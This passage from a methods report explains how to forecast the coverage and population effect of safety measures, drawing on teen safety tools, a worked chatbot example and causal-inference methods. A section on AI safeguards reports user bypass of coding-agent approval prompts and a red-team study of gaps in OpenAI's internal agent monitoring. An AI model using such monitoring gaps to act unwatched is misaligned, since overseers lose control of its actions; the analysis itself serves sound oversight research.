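For the last step, a forecaster needs tests of the measure in use. Testers for the Fairplay report, including the Meta whistleblower Arturo Béjar and academic security researchers, examined 47 of the 53 teen safety features that Meta listed for Instagram. They created test accounts representing teenagers, supervising parents and strangers who might target teenagers. They wrote a realistic scenario for each feature and ran it on iPhones in March, June and July 2025.

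They rated 30 features red, 9 yellow and 8 green. A red feature was either no longer available or so weak that a user could get round it in under three minutes. Horwitz reported for Reuters that anti-bullying filters, for example, failed to react even to the harassing phrases in Meta's press release about them. A night-time quiet mode did work, as did a rule requiring parents to approve changes to a child's settings. Meta said the report misrepresented its efforts on teen safety, according to The Independent.

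The figure of 8 out of 47, or 17%, does not belong in the last row of a coverage chain, because it is a share of features, some of which matter far more than others, and the testers did not measure how often teenagers come to harm. A feature could also receive a yellow rating just because users had to find it and turn it on, so a forecaster who had already allowed for low uptake would count the same weakness twice. Ratings also go out of date. In March 2025 the testers could message a teenager from an adult's account that the teenager did not follow, but Meta appears to have fixed this later.

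The test is more useful for judging one feature at a time. Zuckerberg testified that 99% of the teenagers Meta had placed in its strictest content setting were still in it a year later. But Fairplay lists Instagram's Sensitive Content Controls, which are set to their strictest level by default on teen accounts, among the ineffective tools. If the testers are right, the setting gave these teenagers little of the protection its name suggests, even though nearly all of them kept it.

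The full-coverage effect needs the same care. If the chatbot company's test included the setting's ordinary lapses, the last step should cover only failures the test did not include, such as a version of the app in which the switch does nothing.

### Coverage of AI safeguards

Users of coding agents often turn off safeguards that are on by default. Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, originally asked the user to approve each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the study, attributes part of the increase to users adjusting the product as they became familiar with it.

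Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer figures. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval. 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, usually one broad enough to permit almost anything. The first figure is a share of sessions and the others are shares of users, so they are not interchangeable. The 62% also includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once. The first figure is the best guide to how many sessions approval covers, and it means that full approval was in force at the start of at most 75% of sessions.

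Manual approval also stopped few dangerous commands when it was on. Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers in which a single approval request was replaced with one for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If real users behave like the testers, and dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, manual approval would stop at most 0.75 × 13.6%, or about 10%, of dangerous commands.

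An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. On these figures, auto mode would stop as many dangerous commands as manual approval even if it ran in only 11% of sessions and the rest had no protection. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and testers who were not working on their own projects had less reason to be careful. But real users would have to catch several times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to close the gap.

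Developers also monitor the agents that work inside their own companies. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of agent activity fell outside its monitoring, mostly from custom or local setups, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. Two outside researchers, Rein and Kaufman (2026), later examined the system as it stood up to 21 July and described the exercise in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. According to Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*, they estimated that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that used OpenAI's stronger models through another internal route, the estimate was only about 75% to 94%. Eligibility is just the first step toward effective monitoring, so the share that OpenAI monitored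 effectively may have been lower.

Such figures would be more useful if developers published them regularly for the same kinds of traffic. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* similarly proposes three measurements for the public to follow, including the oversight of internal agents.

Uptake of provenance labels, which record that content came from an AI system, is harder to estimate. Unlabelled AI images can be difficult to tell from photographs, so an evaluator cannot just collect images online and count how many AI-generated ones lack a label. The evaluator can instead generate a known set of images, post them on the services people use, and count how many still have a visible label. This measures how often labels survive posting and are shown to users, but only for the generators and services in the sample. An estimate for all AI-generated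 images would also need the share that comes from generators that don't add labels.

### Opt-in, default and mandatory measures

| Type | Measure and date | Share covered | Denominator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Instagram supervision, end of 2022 | Under 10% | Teenagers on Instagram | The Washington Post |
| Opt-in | Snapchat Family Center, January 2024 | About 2%, or less if the count is worldwide | Teenage users in the US | U.S. Senate |
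| Opt-in | Discord Family Center, February 2024 | At most 0.6% | Monthly US users under 18 | Citron; The Hill |
| Default | Instagram's strictest content setting, January 2024 | 99% after a year | Teenagers whom Meta placed in it | Zuckerberg |
| Default | Approval of actions in Claude Code, mid-2026 | At most 75% | Interactive sessions | Anthropic |

Coverage is far higher for the defaults, but not all of the difference is due to whether the measure starts switched on. Parental supervision usually needs action from two people, while a teenager keeps a default content setting by doing nothing. Some parents also choose not to opt in. When Ipsos (2023) asked parents why they did not use controls, 60% said they trusted their children to make good decisions, 29% were unaware of the tools, and 13% found them ineffective. A default would probably reach most of the families who were unaware of the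 tools, but some parents who trust their children might switch it off.

People keep a default longer when it interrupts them less. Teenagers don't have to do anything to stay on Instagram's default content setting, and they may not know it exists. Claude Code users, by contrast, had to answer dozens or even hundreds of approval requests a day. A forecast that applied the 99% figure from Instagram to Claude Code would have been badly wrong.

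Who can change the setting also matters. Instagram users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen their settings, according to Meta's description of teen accounts in the Fairplay report. On Snapchat, users under 18 could change their default settings without a parent's consent. When senators asked how many had done so in 2023, Spiegel answered that Snap did not have the data, so the share who kept the defaults is unknown.

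A company can also require users to choose for themselves. Apple's iOS 14 asked people whether an app could track them, and many refused. Social Media Today contrasts this with the many privacy settings that most people never change. A forecaster should therefore treat a question that fills the screen and a switch in a menu as different measures, even if both are technically opt-in.

Mandatory measures can also have gaps. Citron told the U.S. Senate that Discord's Teen Safety Assist, which blocks or blurs some images sent to teenagers, was on by default and nobody could turn it off. NCOSE, a campaign group that tested the feature, reported in *Senate Judiciary Committee Grills Big Tech CEOs on Failure to Protect Children* that Discord had not yet fully implemented it. Even when fully implemented, the feature can protect only teenagers whom Discord recognises as teenagers.

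In the invented chain, suppose the company turned the setting on for every teenager it identified, and 95% left it on. Coverage would rise from 3.0% to 47.9%. Making the setting mandatory would raise it only to 50.4%, because the company would still mistake 30% of eligible teenagers for adults. If teenagers could still turn the setting off but the company identified 90% of them instead of 70%, coverage would reach 61.6%. When a setting is already on by default, improving age checks may protect more teenagers than making the setting mandatory.

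### Building the forecast

A forecaster should start with past measures that resemble the new one in who has to act, whether it is on by default, how often it interrupts people, and how the company offers it. The supervision tools on Instagram, Snapchat and Discord are reasonable comparisons for the chatbot's teen setting if a parent has to link an account, but weaker ones if the teenager can turn it on alone.

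The figures for those tools are shares of all teenage users, so they already include the losses from the earlier steps. Entering Snapchat's 2% in the row for "switched on" would count those losses twice. The forecaster can instead compare the tools' figures with the forecast for the whole chain up to "kept on", which is 37,800 out of a million, or 3.8%. That forecast is within the three services' range, from below 1% to just under 10%. A result of 30% would have been a reason to check the steps for a mistake.

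The forecaster next estimates a range for coverage. Suppose they are fairly sure about eligibility and offers but give these 90% ranges for the other steps: 55% to 85% for identification, 5% to 20% for switching on, 60% to 90% for keeping on, and 60% to 95% for working. Multiplying all the low values gives coverage of 0.7%, and multiplying all the high values gives 10.5%. That range is too wide if the errors are independent, because all four values are unlikely to be low at once.

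A simple approximation uses the ratio of the central value to the low value at each step. The natural logarithms of the four ratios are squared and added, and the square root of the sum, converted back from a logarithm, gives a factor of 2.27. The lower limit is therefore 3.0% divided by 2.27, or 1.3%. The same calculation with the high values gives an upper limit of 6.5%. The effect on harmful events would then lie between −0.08 and −0.39 per 1,000, if the teenagers who adopt the setting resemble those who don't.

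Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the estimate for switching the measure on. Varying that estimate across its range, with the other steps held at their central values, would give coverage of 1.5% to 6.0%. A small pilot of the sign-up screen would therefore improve the forecast more than further work on retention. If the errors in different steps are related, for instance because a confusing design both deters new users and drives away existing ones, the true range is wider than 1.3% to 6.5%.

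The forecast also needs a date, because people keep joining and leaving. If 10,000 teenagers turn the setting on each month and 10% of those who already have it on turn it off, the number of users approaches 10,000 ÷ 0.10, or 100,000, the level at which as many people leave each month as join. It reaches about 72,000 after one year and 92,000 after two. A forecaster who ignored the people leaving would expect 240,000 after two years.

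Evidence on abandonment often covers too short a period to forecast long-term use. If 90% of families keep a tool for the first 30 days and 10% of the remaining families drop it each month afterwards, only 28% will still have it after a year. If nobody drops it after the first month, 90% will. The 30-day figure in Zuckerberg's testimony is consistent with both outcomes.

The population may grow as well. Snapchat's daily users aged 13 to 17 rose from 34 million in 2019 to 60 million in 2023, according to Spiegel. If a tool had kept the same number of users over that period, the share of this group it covered would have fallen by more than two-fifths.

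Growth seldom follows a straight line for long. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code users with a rule that lets commands through was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At that pace, it would go from 49.5% in June 2026 to more than 100% within a year. But a product change on 14 August made new sessions on several plans start in auto mode, which ignores the broadest of these rules. The change did not reach everyone at once, because Enterprise customers still had to opt in and users who had set their own default kept it. A forecast should name planned changes of this kind and give figures with and without them.

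### Intentions, early adopters and sign-ups

Surveys of what people want or worry about can be a poor guide to what they will do. *How parents say kids use social media* (Church News, 2023) describes a 2023 survey in which only 28% of parents who worried about inappropriate content said they restricted it, and 26% of those who worried about online predators said they restricted who could contact their child. If the chatbot company asked parents whether they were concerned about harmful exchanges and counted every "yes" as a future user of the safety measure, its forecast could be several times too high.

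Reports of present use can mislead too. *A third of children ages 7-9 use social media apps* (Mostafavi) describes a poll in which only one in six parents of younger social media users said they used no parental controls. This is compatible with the figures of 2% or less from Snapchat and Discord, because the children there were older and the other five in six parents may have had many tools in mind, including controls on the phone itself. But a company that forecast 83% uptake for one particular tool from such a poll would probably be far off. Records of actual use are better evidence than either kind of survey.

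The first people to use a product may be keener than later users. The Next Web reports that nearly 98% of OpenAI's employees use Codex, up from about 40% in August 2025. Codex isn't a safety measure, but a developer that tried out a new safeguard on its own staff would have the same problem. Staff know the product, colleagues can help them with it, and their employer may expect them to use it. Their uptake is closer to an upper limit on customers' uptake than to a forecast of it.

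Forecasts based on early behaviour can also err in the other direction. New users of Claude Code skipped approval less often than experienced users, so a forecast based on people's first sessions would have overestimated how long they would keep checking the agent's actions.

The cumulative number of sign-ups never falls, even if everyone later turns the measure off. In the example with 10,000 new users a month, the company could truthfully announce after two years that 240,000 teenagers had turned the setting on. That is 24% of the million, but only 9.2% of the million would still have it on. The wording of a company's statement sometimes shows whether it has given the cumulative or the current count. Discord counted parents who were "currently connected" on a stated day. Snap wrote that teenagers "have linked" their accounts, which could include some who had since removed the link. If a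 company can supply only one number, a forecaster should ask how many people have the measure on today.

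## Calculating the effect when adopters differ from non-adopters

Even a correct forecast of coverage does not settle how much harm a measure will prevent, because that also depends on who adopts it. The scaling rule avoided the problem by assuming that adopters gain as much, on average, as everyone else would. If a measure starts from no coverage and there is no interference, a version without that assumption is

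population effect = coverage × average effect among those covered.

It is hard to know in advance what future adopters will gain. A more practical approach is to divide the population into groups, estimate the measure's average effect in each, and forecast how far coverage will change in each. Then, from any starting level,

population effect = Σ group share × change in group coverage × group effect.

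This still assumes that uptake is unrelated to benefit within each group, so the groups should separate people who would gain much from people who would gain little.

### Three effects at 20% coverage

Suppose that a fifth of the chatbot's users are high-risk, with 40 harmful events a month per 1,000 users, and the rest are low-risk, with 2.5. The overall rate is still 10 per 1,000. The optional setting prevents 60% of events in each group, or 24 per 1,000 high-risk users and 1.5 per 1,000 low-risk users. At full coverage it would prevent 6 per 1,000 users, as before. The company offers the setting to everyone, so uptake and coverage are the same.

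| Adopters | High-risk uptake | Low-risk uptake | Coverage | Events prevented per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of users | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.2 |
| Mainly low-risk users | 5% | 23.75% | 20% | 0.525 |
| Disproportionately high-risk users | 60% | 10% | 20% | 3.0 |

The figure of 0.525 is the sum of 0.2 × 0.05 × 24 for the high-risk group and 0.8 × 0.2375 × 1.5 for the low-risk group. Coverage is 20% in every row, but the largest effect is almost six times the smallest.

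Selective uptake (uptake that differs between people who would gain much and people who would gain little) matters here even though the setting prevents the same percentage of events in both groups. This is because 60% of a large risk is far more than 60% of a small one. Selective uptake would make no difference only if the setting prevented the same number of events per 1,000 people in each group.

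The size of the error in the scaling rule is a covariance:

population effect = coverage × full-coverage effect + covariance of coverage and individual effect.

When the effect is measured as events prevented, the covariance is positive if people who would gain more are also more likely to adopt the measure. It is +1.8 per 1,000 when high-risk users are more likely to adopt and −0.675 per 1,000 when low-risk users are.

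Health researchers sometimes leave this term out. In *What's the uptake?*, Bell, McCullough and colleagues (2017) propose multiplying an intervention's effect in trials by its rate of uptake. One example is delayed prescribing, in which a patient with a cough or cold gets a prescription to use only if the illness does not improve. It cut antibiotic use by 64% in trials, and about 19% of the doctors approached took part, so the estimated reduction across the population is 12%. If doctors who already prescribe few antibiotics are the most willing to try the method, the true reduction will be smaller, because those doctors account for fewer prescriptions.

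### Who adopts in practice

People at higher risk are often less likely to adopt a voluntary measure. Ruotsalainen, Valtanen and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the Factors Associated With Digital Health Intervention Uptake*, invited 6,975 Finnish adults to use an app that supports healthy habits, and 18.5% of them started. Daily smokers made up 9.7% of those invited but only 4.4% of adopters. An evaluator who has figures like these can calculate uptake within a group:

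group uptake = overall uptake × group's share of adopters / group's share of the population.

Uptake among daily smokers was therefore 18.5% × 4.4/9.7, or about 8%, compared with nearly 20% among people who smoked occasionally or not at all. If uptake of the chatbot setting were lower among high-risk users by the same ratio, the setting would prevent about 0.73 events per 1,000 at 20% coverage instead of 1.2.

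How much adopters appear to differ from non-adopters also depends on which risk the evaluator compares. The average body mass index was 27.5 among adopters and 27.3 among non-adopters, so comparing only that measure would have suggested that uptake was close to random. Everyone invited had already completed a health survey, and people who ignore such surveys may also be less interested in a health app.

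The same pattern may exist in online safety. In a survey of 1,000 American parents, described in the Family Online Safety Institute's *Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds* (2025), those who reported more screen time for their children were less likely to use parental controls. If children who spend longer online meet more harm there, the families that controls could help most are the least likely to use them. But controls can also reduce screen time, which may partly explain the lower screen time in families that use them. The Finnish study avoided this problem because participants answered its health questions two to four months before the researchers offered them the app.

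Risk and coverage may also be linked among users of coding agents. According to The Decoder, the experienced Claude Code users who skip approval more often may also give the agent more ambitious tasks. If those tasks involve more commands that could do damage, approval is most often missing in the riskiest sessions.

Selection can change direction as coverage grows. In *Screening and Selection*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2020) studied American women at age 40, when annual mammograms were first recommended for them. The share of women who had a mammogram in a given year rose from 10% to 35%, while the share of screened women diagnosed with cancer fell from 0.84% to 0.56%. If the 10% who would have been screened anyway still had a rate of 0.84%, the rate among the 25% who were screened because of the recommendation was about 0.45%.

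Women who sought screening before the recommended age had more cancer than the general population, perhaps because some of them had a reason to worry. Women who responded to the recommendation had invasive cancer less often than those who never came. Einav and colleagues used this pattern to estimate what would happen if the recommended age rose from 40 to 45. Their estimate of additional deaths more than tripled when they assumed that a random group of women responded to the recommendation.

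The chatbot company could make a similar mistake if it advertised the setting to everyone and estimated the campaign's benefit from the risk among existing adopters. Suppose those adopters turned the setting on after a bad experience. Their risk would be high, but the people who respond to the advertisement may be cautious users who rarely encounter harmful exchanges. The group formula therefore uses the *change* in each group's coverage.

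### Actions that change the chance of being covered

Most real actions, such as a prompt or an advertisement, only make people more likely to have a measure. Diaz Munoz and van der Laan (2011), in *Population Intervention Causal Effects Based on Stochastic Interventions*, defined effects for actions of this kind. A stochastic intervention gives each person a probability of treatment, which can depend on the person's characteristics. If q(x) is the new probability of coverage for users with characteristics x, the average outcome is

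E[Y under q] = average over users of {q(x) × E[Y(1) | x] + (1 − q(x)) × E[Y(0) | x]}.

If q(x) is 1 for everyone, this is the average outcome at full coverage. Subtracting the present average gives the population intervention effect.

In *Incremental causal effects*, Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021) use the example of counselling for people on probation. Authorities can hardly force everybody to attend or to stay away, but they could make attendance more likely by helping people pay for public transport.

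The new probabilities can come from outside the data or from a change to present uptake. *Calibrated Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Intervention Effects* (Schmidt and Wikle, 2026) draws this distinction. For example, a forecast that 30% of high-risk users will adopt the chatbot setting comes from outside the data if it is based on a comparable service. If the forecast is instead that a prompt will double everyone's odds of adopting the setting, the new probabilities are calculated from present uptake.

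In *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions* (2017), Kennedy proposed multiplying the odds of having the measure. The odds are the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it. As *Nonparametric Estimation of Conditional Incremental Effects* (2022) illustrates, doubling the odds raises a 25% chance to 40% and a 50% chance to about 67%. A chance of 0% or 100% stays the same.

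Suppose the chatbot setting covers 5% of high-risk users and 23.75% of low-risk users. Doubling everyone's odds of adoption would raise these figures to 9.5% and 38.4%. Total coverage would rise from 20% to 32.6%, and the setting would prevent another 0.39 events per 1,000 users. The scaling rule would predict 0.76, almost twice as many, because it does not account for most of the new adopters being low-risk. However, a company cannot directly double the odds, and Kennedy acknowledges that this kind of intervention will often be more descriptive than prescriptive. It is better suited to showing how outcomes vary with uptake than to forecasting the result of a particular prompt.

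A modified treatment policy starts from what each person would do anyway and changes it by a stated rule. Examples in *Nonparametric Causal Effects Based on Longitudinal Modified Treatment Policies* (Díaz, Williams and colleagues, 2021) include raising daily exercise to 30 minutes for everyone who does less and having a random half of smokers quit for good. The chatbot company might leave the setting on for everyone who already has it on and switch it on for a random tenth of the others.

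That policy would raise coverage by 9.5 percentage points among high-risk users and by about 7.6 among low-risk users. A stochastic intervention could reach the same coverage in each group by assigning the setting at random to everyone, so some people would lose it and others would gain it. If adopters and non-adopters in the same group are alike, the average outcome is the same either way. The policy that leaves the setting on for people who already have it is much closer to what a company would do.

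Díaz and colleagues' definition lets a rule use what a person would do when the rule is applied, but not what the person would have done earlier if nobody had intervened. *Modified treatment policies that depend on the sequence of natural treatment values* (2026) points out that this excludes policies that impose a delay. If a company makes users wait 30 days before they can turn off a safeguard, whether it is on today depends on what they wanted a month ago. To evaluate the waiting period, an analyst needs a broader definition that also lets the rule use those earlier choices.

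### The effect per additional person covered

When every additional user costs money, a planner may want to know how much harm each one prevents. Zhou and Opacic (2022), in *Marginal Interventional Effects*, divide the change in the average outcome by the change in coverage:

interventional effect = (new average outcome − present average outcome) / (new coverage − present coverage).

This is the population intervention effect per additional person covered. As the action becomes very small, it approaches the marginal interventional effect. Both are weighted averages of the group effects, with more weight on groups where coverage changes more.

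Zhou and Opacic work out the weights for four simple actions. In the chatbot example, with present coverage of 5% among high-risk users and 23.75% among low-risk users, small versions of these actions would have the following effects:

| What the action does to everyone | Events prevented per 1,000 additional people covered |
|---|---|
| Adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of coverage | 6.0 |
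| Multiplies the chance of coverage by the same factor | 2.6 |
| Multiplies the odds of coverage by the same factor | 2.9 |
| Cuts the chance of having no coverage by the same factor | 6.8 |

An advertisement that appeals mainly to people who already like such settings might resemble the row with 2.6, while switching the setting on for randomly chosen non-users matches the row with 6.8. If both cost the same per additional user, switching the setting on costs well under half as much for the same reduction in harm.

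The pattern of uptake does not always matter this much. Zhou and Opacic applied the four actions to data on 5,735 seriously ill hospital patients, some of whom had a tube inserted into the heart to measure its function. Using machine learning, they estimated that the procedure lowered survival after 180 days by 4.2 to 5.2 percentage points per additional patient, depending on the action. Each estimate had a standard error of at least 1.2 points, so the data do not show that the choice of action made a difference.

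Dividing by the change in coverage can also hide an effect. Suppose that for every 1,000 users, a redesigned menu leads 10 high-risk users to turn the chatbot setting off and 10 low-risk users to turn it on. The change in coverage is zero, so the interventional effect is undefined, yet there would be about 0.22 more harmful events per 1,000 users. Evaluators should report the undivided effect as well.

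Heckman and Vytlacil's policy-relevant treatment effect, introduced in 2001, is a closely related measure from economics. It is also the change in outcome per net person a policy moves into treatment, but it is defined for people with the same background characteristics. If risk group is the only characteristic in the chatbot example, the policy-relevant effect is 24 events prevented per 1,000 additional high-risk users and 1.5 per 1,000 additional low-risk users. Zhou and Opacic's measure weights these two effects by how many people the policy brings in from each group. Weighting by group size instead would give 6 events prevented per 1,000 additional users for every policy, even one that recruited only low-risk users.

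The economists' approach also allows for unrecorded differences. In their model, each person has a hidden resistance to treatment and accepts treatment when the incentives outweigh that resistance. The marginal treatment effect is the average effect among people with a given level of resistance. For example, young people who expect to gain a lot from college may have little resistance to enrolling, so a subsidy that brings in students who are more reluctant could benefit each of them less.

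Estimating effects in this model requires an instrument, something that changes uptake but affects the outcome in no other way. Researchers have used distance to the nearest college as an instrument. The chatbot company could randomly vary how prominently it displays the setting. Zhou and Opacic show that if there is no hidden selection, the marginal treatment effect reduces to the average effect for people with the same recorded characteristics, and the group formula applies.

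### Two ways to estimate the effect from user records

So far, the effect in each group has been an assumption. An evaluator who has to estimate it from records of ordinary use cannot just compare people who have the setting with people who don't. Suppose 100,000 people use the chatbot, and 60% of high-risk users and 10% of low-risk users have the setting on. In one month, the records show:

| Group | Setting | Users | Harmful events | Events per 1,000 |
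|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | On | 12,000 | 192 | 16 |
| High-risk | Off | 8,000 | 320 | 40 |
| Low-risk | On | 8,000 | 8 | 1 |
| Low-risk | Off | 72,000 | 180 | 2.5 |

In total, users with the setting on had 200 events, or 10 per 1,000, while the others had 500, or 6.25 per 1,000. The setting prevents 60% of events in each risk group, but a simple comparison would make it appear to increase harm by more than half, only because high-risk users are much more likely to turn it on.

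The company now plans a campaign that it expects to raise coverage to 70% of high-risk users and 35% of low-risk users. The evaluator can estimate the effect by predicting outcomes with G-computation, the g-formula method from the study of South Africa's child support grant. The evaluator first calculates each group's event rate with the setting on and off, as in the last column of the table. If there are too many characteristics for a table, a regression can estimate these rates. The evaluator then predicts each user's rate by averaging the two rates, weighted by the user's new chance of coverage. The predicted rate is 0.7 × 16 + 0.3 × 40 = 23.2 per 1,000 for a high-risk user and 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 2.5 = 1.975 per 1,000 for a low-risk user.

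The last step is to average these predictions over all users, which gives 0.2 × 23.2 + 0.8 × 1.975 = 6.22 events per 1,000. The present rate is 7.0, so the campaign would prevent 0.78 events per 1,000. The scaling rule would have predicted 1.32 prevented events per 1,000, since coverage rises by 22 percentage points.

Inverse probability weighting uses the outcomes that users had but changes how much each user counts. The evaluator estimates each user's present chance of having the setting on, known as the propensity score, which is 60% for high-risk users and 10% for low-risk users. Each user's weight is the probability of their current status (on or off) after the campaign, divided by its probability now. A low-risk user with the setting on gets a weight of 0.35/0.10 = 3.5, because such users would be 3.5 times as common after the campaign. The other weights are 0.70/0.60 for high-risk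 users with the setting on, 0.30/0.40 for high-risk users with it off, and 0.65/0.90 for low-risk users with it off.

The evaluator multiplies the events in each row by the weight and adds the results, which gives 224 + 240 + 28 + 130 = 622 events among 100,000 users, or 6.22 per 1,000. The methods agree exactly here because both use the same four rows. With many characteristics they can disagree, because g-computation depends on a correct model of outcomes and weighting depends on a correct model of who adopts the measure. In *G-computation of average treatment effects on the treated and the untreated*, Wang, Nianogo and Arah (2017) advise using both where possible, or a doubly robust method, which needs only one of the models to be right.

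Wang and colleagues also show how to estimate the effect of extending a measure to everyone who lacks it. The analyst keeps these people's actual outcomes and predicts only what would have happened with the measure. In their example, based on survey data from India, having at least a high school education lowered the risk of angina by an estimated 1.9 percentage points among people with that education and would have lowered it by an estimated 1.2 points among the rest. The second estimate is the relevant one for a plan to educate more people, although its 95% confidence interval runs from a 3.6-point fall to a 1.0-point rise.

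### What the estimates assume

Both methods assume that no unmeasured characteristic influences both uptake and harm. Suppose the high-risk users who turned the setting on were more careful than the other high-risk users, and would have had 30 events per 1,000 without it, compared with 40 among the others. If the setting prevents 60% of events, the adopters' actual rate is 12 per 1,000. An evaluator who compared 12 with 40 would conclude that the setting prevents 28 events per 1,000 adopters, when it prevents 18. The evaluator couldn't detect this error from the records alone, because they don't show how careful people are.

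The model must also use characteristics recorded before people adopted the measure. If parental controls have already reduced screen time in some families, comparing families with the same screen time removes part of the controls' effect from the estimate.

A bench test avoids both problems because it doesn't require comparing adopters with non-adopters. The evaluator still has to convert per-prompt results into per-person results, and now has to do so separately for each risk group.

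The methods also need overlap: each kind of user must include some people with the measure and some without it. If no low-risk user had the chatbot setting on, there would be no direct evidence of its effect on that group. If only a few did, weighting would make the shortage obvious, because those few would receive very large weights. Bonvini and colleagues warn that simple regression can hide the shortage by extrapolating from other groups. Even in the example, the rate for low-risk users with the setting on is based on only eight events.

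Estimating the effect of a realistic change in coverage often requires less overlap than estimating the full-coverage effect. As Schmidt and Wikle state the requirement, the new policy must not put anyone in a condition that never currently occurs among people like them. If hospitals' contracts prevent them from using a certain filter, nobody can observe its effect on hospital users. The full-coverage effect includes those users, but the effect of a campaign aimed at other customers does not depend on them, because their coverage stays at zero.

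Finally, the measure must be well defined. Suppose the chatbot setting has a strict and a lenient mode, and most current adopters choose the strict one. Their results would not predict the effect of switching on the lenient mode by default. Zhou and Opacic add that the action must affect outcomes only by changing coverage. An advertisement that taught people to avoid harmful exchanges would violate this condition, even if no one who saw it turned the setting on. Both methods also assume no interference.

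### Carrying uncertainty through the calculation

Bell and colleagues give confidence intervals for trial effects and for uptake, but not for the products of the two, which they use to rank interventions. They rank delayed prescribing above a blood test for procalcitonin, a sign of bacterial infection, with population impacts of 12.0% and 9.4%. But the trials of the blood test were compatible with a reduction in prescriptions of 14% to 83%. At the test's estimated uptake of about 15%, its impact could be from 2% to 13%, so the ranking is far from certain.

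An evaluator can use simulation to estimate the uncertainty in the population effect. Each run draws plausible values for the uptake and effect in each group, then calculates the population effect with the group formula. After several thousand runs, the middle 90% of the results gives a 90% range for the population effect. If the errors in two inputs are likely to be correlated, the simulation should draw both inputs from a joint distribution that includes the correlation.

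When a single set of records supplies all the estimates, the evaluator can use the bootstrap. The evaluator draws a new sample of users from the records, with some users appearing more than once and others not at all, and repeats the entire analysis on it. Wang and colleagues do this 500 times and take the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap covers the uncertainty in the records, but the evaluator has to add the uncertainty in any forecast of future uptake.

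Bayesian analysts use a model to generate many plausible sets of outcome rates and calculate the effect for each set. Schmidt and Wikle explain that if the new coverage comes from outside the data, only the outcome rates and the mix of users need to vary. If the new coverage is defined as a change to present uptake, such as a doubling of the odds, present uptake must vary too. They also warn that intervals from flexible models can miss the true effect too often, and they provide a correction that reduced bias and made the intervals more reliable in their simulations.

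Uncertainty about who will adopt can matter more than uncertainty about how many will. Suppose the chatbot setting has no users yet, and the evaluator's central estimates are 20% coverage (90% range 15% to 26%), a 60% reduction in events (90% range 50% to 72%), and equal uptake in the two risk groups. High-risk users might be anywhere from half as likely to twice as likely as low-risk users to adopt the setting. If only this ratio varies, the effect could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.8 events prevented per 1,000.

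If the three errors are independent, the logarithm method from the coverage forecast gives a combined range of about 0.7–2.0. Leaving out the difference between the groups would narrow the range to 0.85–1.65 and make the forecast look much more precise than it is.

For a planning scenario, the evaluator may set coverage at 50% and estimate the result. Coverage then has no uncertainty, but the effect and the mix of people who make up the 50% are still uncertain.

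### When nobody knows the adopters' risk

A new measure has no adopters to study, and a company may not know which of its users are at high risk, but the evaluator can still calculate limits on the effect. At 20% coverage, the chatbot setting would prevent 4.8 events per 1,000 if all the adopters were high-risk and 0.3 if none were. Without any information about risk groups, and provided that the setting never causes harm, the limits would be 0 and 6, because the adopters might include none or all of the people who would benefit.

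Limits like these become more useful as coverage rises. At 90% coverage, the setting would prevent between 3.6 and 5.85 events per 1,000, no matter who the remaining 10% were. Selective uptake is therefore a much bigger problem for an optional setting than for a default that nearly everyone keeps.

A few scenarios within the limits are more informative than a single figure. Einav and colleagues compare their estimated pattern of uptake with random uptake and with a recommendation aimed at women who have higher rates of cancer. For the chatbot, the evaluator could report 1.2 for random uptake, 0.73 if high-risk users are as reluctant as the Finnish smokers, and 3.0 if the company recruits 60% of high-risk users. Random uptake is a convenient central case, but the evidence from health apps and parental controls suggests that it may be optimistic for a measure that people have to seek out.

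It also helps to report how selective uptake would have to be to change the decision. Suppose the company could spend the same money on another measure that reliably prevents 0.9 events per 1,000. At 20% coverage, the setting is the better choice only if high-risk users are at least 62% as likely as low-risk users to adopt it. A manager who doubts the ratio is that high can choose the other measure without knowing the exact figure.

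The company may be able to replace the scenarios with data soon after launch. If it already records harmful exchanges, it can compare how many occurred in the month before launch among people who later turned the setting on and people who did not. This works only if the records cover both groups equally well. Mammograms detect cancer and lead to its treatment, so Einav and colleagues had no direct record of cancer among women who were never screened and had to estimate it with a clinical model. A safety tool that alerts parents to harmful exchanges has the same limitation if the company logs those exchanges only for families that use the tool.

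## When the effect on each person depends on how many others are covered

Multiplying an effect by coverage, whether for everyone at once or group by group, assumes that a measure changes outcomes only for the people who have it. Vaccines often violate this assumption. A vaccinated child is less likely to catch measles and so less likely to pass it to an unvaccinated classmate, whose risk therefore depends on how many other children are vaccinated. This is called interference, meaning that one unit's outcome depends on whether other units are covered. Interference can also reduce the benefit of an AI safeguard, for instance when a filter on one chatbot leads a person who wants harmful help to use another.

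With interference, a person no longer has just one outcome with the measure and one without it, but a pair of outcomes for every coverage level. Write Y(1; c) for the average outcome with the measure when coverage is c, and Y(0; c) for the average outcome without it. If uptake is random, the population's average outcome is

Y(c) = c × Y(1; c) + (1 − c) × Y(0; c).

Under the scaling rule, the two averages on the right stay the same at every coverage level, and only their weights change. With interference, the averages change too. The full-coverage effect compares Y(1; 100%) with Y(0; 0%), so an evaluator can't infer from it the effect at coverage levels in between.

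### Direct, indirect, total and overall effects

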